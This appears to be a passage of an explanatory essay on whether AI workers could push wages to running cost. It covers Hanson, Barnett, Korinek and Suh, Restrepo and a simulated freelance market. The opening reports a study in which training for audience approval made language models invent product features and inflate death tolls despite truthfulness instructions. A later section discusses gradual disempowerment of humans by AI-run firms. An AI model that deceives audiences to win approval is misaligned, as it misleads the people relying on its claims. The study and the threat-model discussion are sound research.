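Deception increased in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In a pitch for a watch case, a model added a silicone material that was not in the product description. In a post about a bombing, a model changed the death toll from "at least 78" to 80. The largest increase was for Qwen on social media, from about 17 to 49 deceptive posts out of 1,024. Llama's deceptive sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27.

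The paper's abstract makes the link between success and dishonesty look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Within a single model, success and dishonesty did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly won any more often, and Llama's social media posts won more often while becoming more accurate.

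El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, education and income instead of life stories. On average, the models gained at least as much in sales and elections as in the first experiment, and about as much on social media. Misleading sales claims still rose by 18% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, even though the models won more votes, so the dishonesty in the first experiment depended partly on the audience.

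A simulated audience lets researchers change one thing at a time and see what training for approval does to a model. El and Zou found that this training can make a model less honest even when nobody asks for dishonesty. The simulation does not measure how large the effect would be in a real market, where buyers return bad products, leave reviews and sue. The simulated customers judged only the pitches, much like Alexander's coffee drinkers, who know nothing about the pesticide. GPT-4o-mini may also prefer writing that resembles its own.

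El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is very close to the gain in the simulation, so the training also made the pitches more persuasive to humans. The test does not show that false claims caused the improvement, since only about one pitch in forty was deceptive and the participants had no product to compare the pitches with.

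El and Zou also encountered a restraint of the kind Alexander calls coordination. When they tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, the company's system rejected the job because it blocks training on election content. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

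## What happens to wages when workers can be copied

People take about twenty years to raise and train, which is one reason English wages took so long to adjust. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen if anyone could copy a trained worker like a computer file. He imagined "uploads", computer models of individual human brains that behave as the originals would. One of them is a contract lawyer who does not mind whether more copies of her exist. She agrees to be copied if someone offers to pay for it and the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school. If lawyers' wages are high enough, it can even borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan from its earnings.

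Copying therefore continues until a lawyer earns barely enough to make another copy worthwhile. This takes only a few willing uploads, because each can supply as many lawyers as clients will hire. When the copying stops, there are more lawyers than before, but many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and a large share of the profession may be copies of one person.

The wage falls because the number of lawyers grows, as in Malthus's model. Selection affects only how far it falls. If all uploads had the same lowest acceptable wage, pay would stop falling there. If they differ, those who accept the least keep making copies after the others have stopped, and everyone's pay falls towards the lowest wage that any upload will accept.

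Hanson returned to the idea in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). In a passage quoted in a review on the economics site Econlib, he predicts that wages would fall to nearly the full cost of the hardware that runs each copied brain. The prediction assumes that enough uploads agree to be copied and that they don't band together to limit their numbers. Talent would stop earning a premium, because the most gifted lawyer would be as easy to copy as anyone else. Employers who now hire few lawyers because lawyers are expensive would hire more of them, and fewer janitors.

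The case of an ordinary AI worker is simpler, because its owner decides how many copies to run. The owner gains from another copy as long as it earns more than its running cost, meaning the cost of the hardware and energy it uses. Running cost takes the place of subsistence income, which is why Alexander expects copying to use up any spare resources.

### How fast copies could bring pay down

Copying mainly changes ψ, which measures how strongly the number of workers responds to pay. In England ψ was below 0.01 a year. If the AI workforce doubled in a year whenever pay was twice running cost, ψ would be 1. Half of any gap between pay and running cost would then disappear in about 1.4 years if α, the weight of the fixed factor in production, were 0.5, and in about 14 years if α were 0.05. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured ψ for AI workers.

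*Data Insights*, a series of short analyses from the research group Epoch AI, estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A human population that doubled every twenty-five years, the fastest rate Ricardo mentions, would need 55 years to grow 4.6-fold. The estimate shows that the biological limit on human population growth does not apply to AI workers, but it does not measure how strongly their supply responds to pay, because investors also build data centres in the hope of future profits.

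Even so, pay can stay above running cost while technology is improving. With ψ at 1 and productivity growing by 10% a year, the steady-growth formula puts pay 22% above running cost if α is 0.5, and at more than seven times running cost if α is 0.05.

### Why human wages lose their floor

In the original model, a shrinking population eventually lifts any wage below subsistence. AI workers remove this protection. If an AI worker does an hour of legal work for 50 cents of computing, a client has no reason to pay an equally able person more. If people leave the profession, the owners of AI workers run more copies, and the wage stays where it was.

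The 50-cent price can change. While chips are scarce, their owners can charge whatever the work is worth, and a human lawyer can charge the same. The price falls towards running cost only as manufacturers build more chips. A person might also live well on 50 cents if AI workers make food and housing a hundred times cheaper. Whether people can live on their wages therefore depends on whether something they need stays expensive however many workers there are.

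Matthew Barnett argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that AGI will probably push wages that low. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical tasks and any that people invent later. He uses "subsistence level" to mean the minimum income needed to stay alive, which is lower than the income at which a human population is stable.

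Barnett starts with a simple case in which AI workers multiply faster than the factories, roads and railways they work with, so each extra worker adds less and wages fall. He points out that the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. But he calls this case potentially misleading, because AI workers could also build railways and invent better technology. If workers, machines and all other inputs doubled together, output would double and wages would stay the same. Wages fall in the long run only if some essential input, such as land or energy, cannot grow with the rest.

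Technological progress can outweigh that scarcity, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years, but he doubts it can forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10 to the power of 129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding AI workers lowers wages, down to the cost of the energy an AI worker needs. That could be less than a person needs, since people get tired and lose concentration. Land that grows food could also hold computers, so a large enough AI workforce might bid up the price of food beyond what a human worker earns.

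He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He calls these figures guesses, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer human service. The argument from physical limits gives them little support, because progress could continue for many centuries before reaching those limits. The odds for the next hundred years depend mainly on how soon progress slows and how scarce land and energy become.

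### Comparative advantage

As many economists point out, people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning work at which they are least inferior to AI, but this does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose an AI worker that costs 50 cents an hour can draft ten contracts or answer twenty letters in that time, while a person can draft one contract or answer ten letters. The person should answer letters, because answering one means giving up a tenth of a contract, while the AI worker would give up half of one. But the AI worker answers letters for 2.5 cents each, so the person's ten letters earn at most 25 cents an hour.

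A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes the same objection and adds that there are fewer horses today than in the past. Comparative advantage determines who does which job, but the wage depends on how many other workers can do that job.

### When wages would hold up

The forecast is much less bleak without a fixed factor. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power grows without limit. Each worker's wage settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace them, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Yet total wages are still higher than before AGI, because otherwise some workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before.

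Restrepo says this argument fails if AI uses up a finite resource that people also need, or if doubling all inputs less than doubles output. The argument also assumes that workers who move to the zone need no other equipment, because his model contains only labour and computing power. Real workers need tools and buildings, and investors would move these to fully automated factories if they earned a higher return there. Wages could then fall even without a shortage of land. The result also applies only to total wages, so individual workers can lose even if the total doesn't fall.

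In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate four scenarios to study the years before machines can do everything. They divide work into many small tasks, which machines take over in order of difficulty. Each task makes the others more valuable, so at first automation raises the wages of people who do the remaining tasks. But if machines take over tasks faster than the economy builds up capital, too many people compete for the tasks that remain, and wages can fall.

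| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

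In both AGI scenarios, wages end up at what a worker in this model would earn without machines. Korinek and Suh call this a collapse because they compare it with wages that machines have already raised. Restrepo is more reassuring because the comparison there is with wages in an economy without computing power.

The forecast for wages is worse if production also depends on a resource in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh assumed that a tenth of output goes to the owners of such a resource, such as minerals, wages in their business-as-usual scenario peaked after about ten years. After 25 years labour was no longer scarcer than capital, even though some tasks still required people. That simulation left out general improvements in technology. In a separate extension, they let AI automate research too, which raised the returns to every input, including labour.

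The disagreement is therefore mostly about how important the fixed factor remains and how long technology can offset its scarcity. If the AI workforce multiplies by 4.6 each year and other equipment keeps pace, the earlier wage equation implies that productivity must grow by about 8% a year to keep wages steady when α is 0.05, and must more than double every year when α is 0.5. Natural resources receive a small share of income in modern economies, which favours the lower figure. But α fell in England with the switch to coal, and it could rise again if AI workers make everything cheap except land and energy.

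Some optimists reject the comparison with a growing workforce. They regard AI as capital, a tool that makes people more productive, and expect workers to become managers of AI teams and finally owners who only set goals. They point out that wages rose over the two centuries after power looms replaced weavers. But whether AI counts as capital or labor matters less than whether any valuable work still requires a person. Hanson formally models the same transition in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* and finds that human wages first rise with the economy and later fall as fast as computer prices. Wages rise again if customers keep spending a constant share of income on services that only people can provide. Korinek and Suh similarly find that wages can continue to grow if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

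### Who receives the income

Barnett is optimistic about human welfare overall, even if wages are low, because people could live on investments, state support or charity. In an economy run by AI workers, income goes to the owners of whatever is scarce, perhaps chips at first and later land or energy, much as rent went to Ricardo's landlords. In a numerical example from Hanson's growth model, output grows by 45% a year after the transition instead of 4.3%. People who own a constant share of capital grow richer at that rate even while their wages fall, but those who own nothing depend on others to share. Governments would also have to find new revenue, because tax systems are designed for people who earn wages, as Korinek notes in the talk *The economics of transformative AI*.

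Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that people would keep control of this wealth. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that grow rich from AI can spend money to change laws and public opinion, so each change makes the next one harder to resist.

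Population growth plays only a small part in this argument. Selection acts on firms, as those that insist on human oversight lose business to those that do not, and no single firm or country can stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people remain well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, from an extreme one in which they cannot afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while important jobs still required people, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

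One reply is that AI workers in a Malthusian economy earn only their running cost, so they spend everything on computing and cannot accumulate wealth. Human owners would then keep all the spare income and still decide what the economy produces. If AI workers earned more than they needed, governments could tax the surplus and give it to people.

This reply works best when wages have already fallen to running cost, and during rapid growth they may not have. In the illustration with α at 0.05 and productivity growing by 10% a year, an AI worker earns more than seven times its running cost, which leaves plenty to invest if the AI system controls its own earnings. The conditions that keep human wages high therefore make it easier for AI systems to become rich too. Companies run by AI could also earn lasting profits from their size or their networks of customers, even if individual AI workers earn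 only their running cost.

The reply also assumes that people's property is secure. People who lose their savings today can rebuild them by working, but they could not if their labour were worth 50 cents an hour. They would depend much more on the state to protect their investments or pay them a share of its taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a state would have less reason to do either. Because AI workers are too poor to save, people could keep their wealth in a lawful market, but this does not show that the law would continue to protect them.

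### Evidence from a simulated job market

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AI-Work, a simulated freelance market in which language models compete for jobs. The main comparison of models ran for 100 rounds, and in each round the platform listed 16 jobs, each with a maximum budget. An agent could either bid for jobs or spend the round training a skill, and it could win up to three jobs at a time. The platform chose winners by price and reputation, with some randomness.

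When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another. Winning bids late in the simulation averaged 61% of the client's budget, compared with 71% when prices were secret. The agents also trained less. Chiu and colleagues found lower bids when prices were revealed under every variation of the rules they tried. Among the eight language models compared, GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the budget.

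The experiment shows that language models can drive prices down without any instruction to start a price war. It does not test whether pay falls to running cost, because computing costs the agents nothing and their number is fixed, whereas in Hanson's scenario high pay attracts new copies. Prices stayed well above zero, partly because clients cared about reputation. In a separate test, bids by agents with a more strategic prompt fell from 93% of the budget to 62% as clients gave more weight to price.

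The simulation does include one effect of copying, since an agent can do several jobs at once. This let the agents with the best reputations take a larger share of the work. In a version where agents acted at random, inequality was high when all jobs required the same skill, with a Gini coefficient of 0.70 (0 means equal shares). The coefficient fell to 0.24 when there were 64 skills, because agents could specialize.

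Current employment data cannot settle the question either. In Hanson's model and those of Korinek and Suh, wages can rise while machines do only part of the work, so rising wages today are compatible with a later collapse. Job losses in one occupation would not confirm the forecast, because earlier machines also eliminated occupations without lowering wages in general. A better test would take an occupation in which AI can do every task and compare workers' pay with the cost of the computing that could replace them. Even that would not be enough while displaced workers could move to jobs that AI cannot yet do, since those jobs would keep their wages up.
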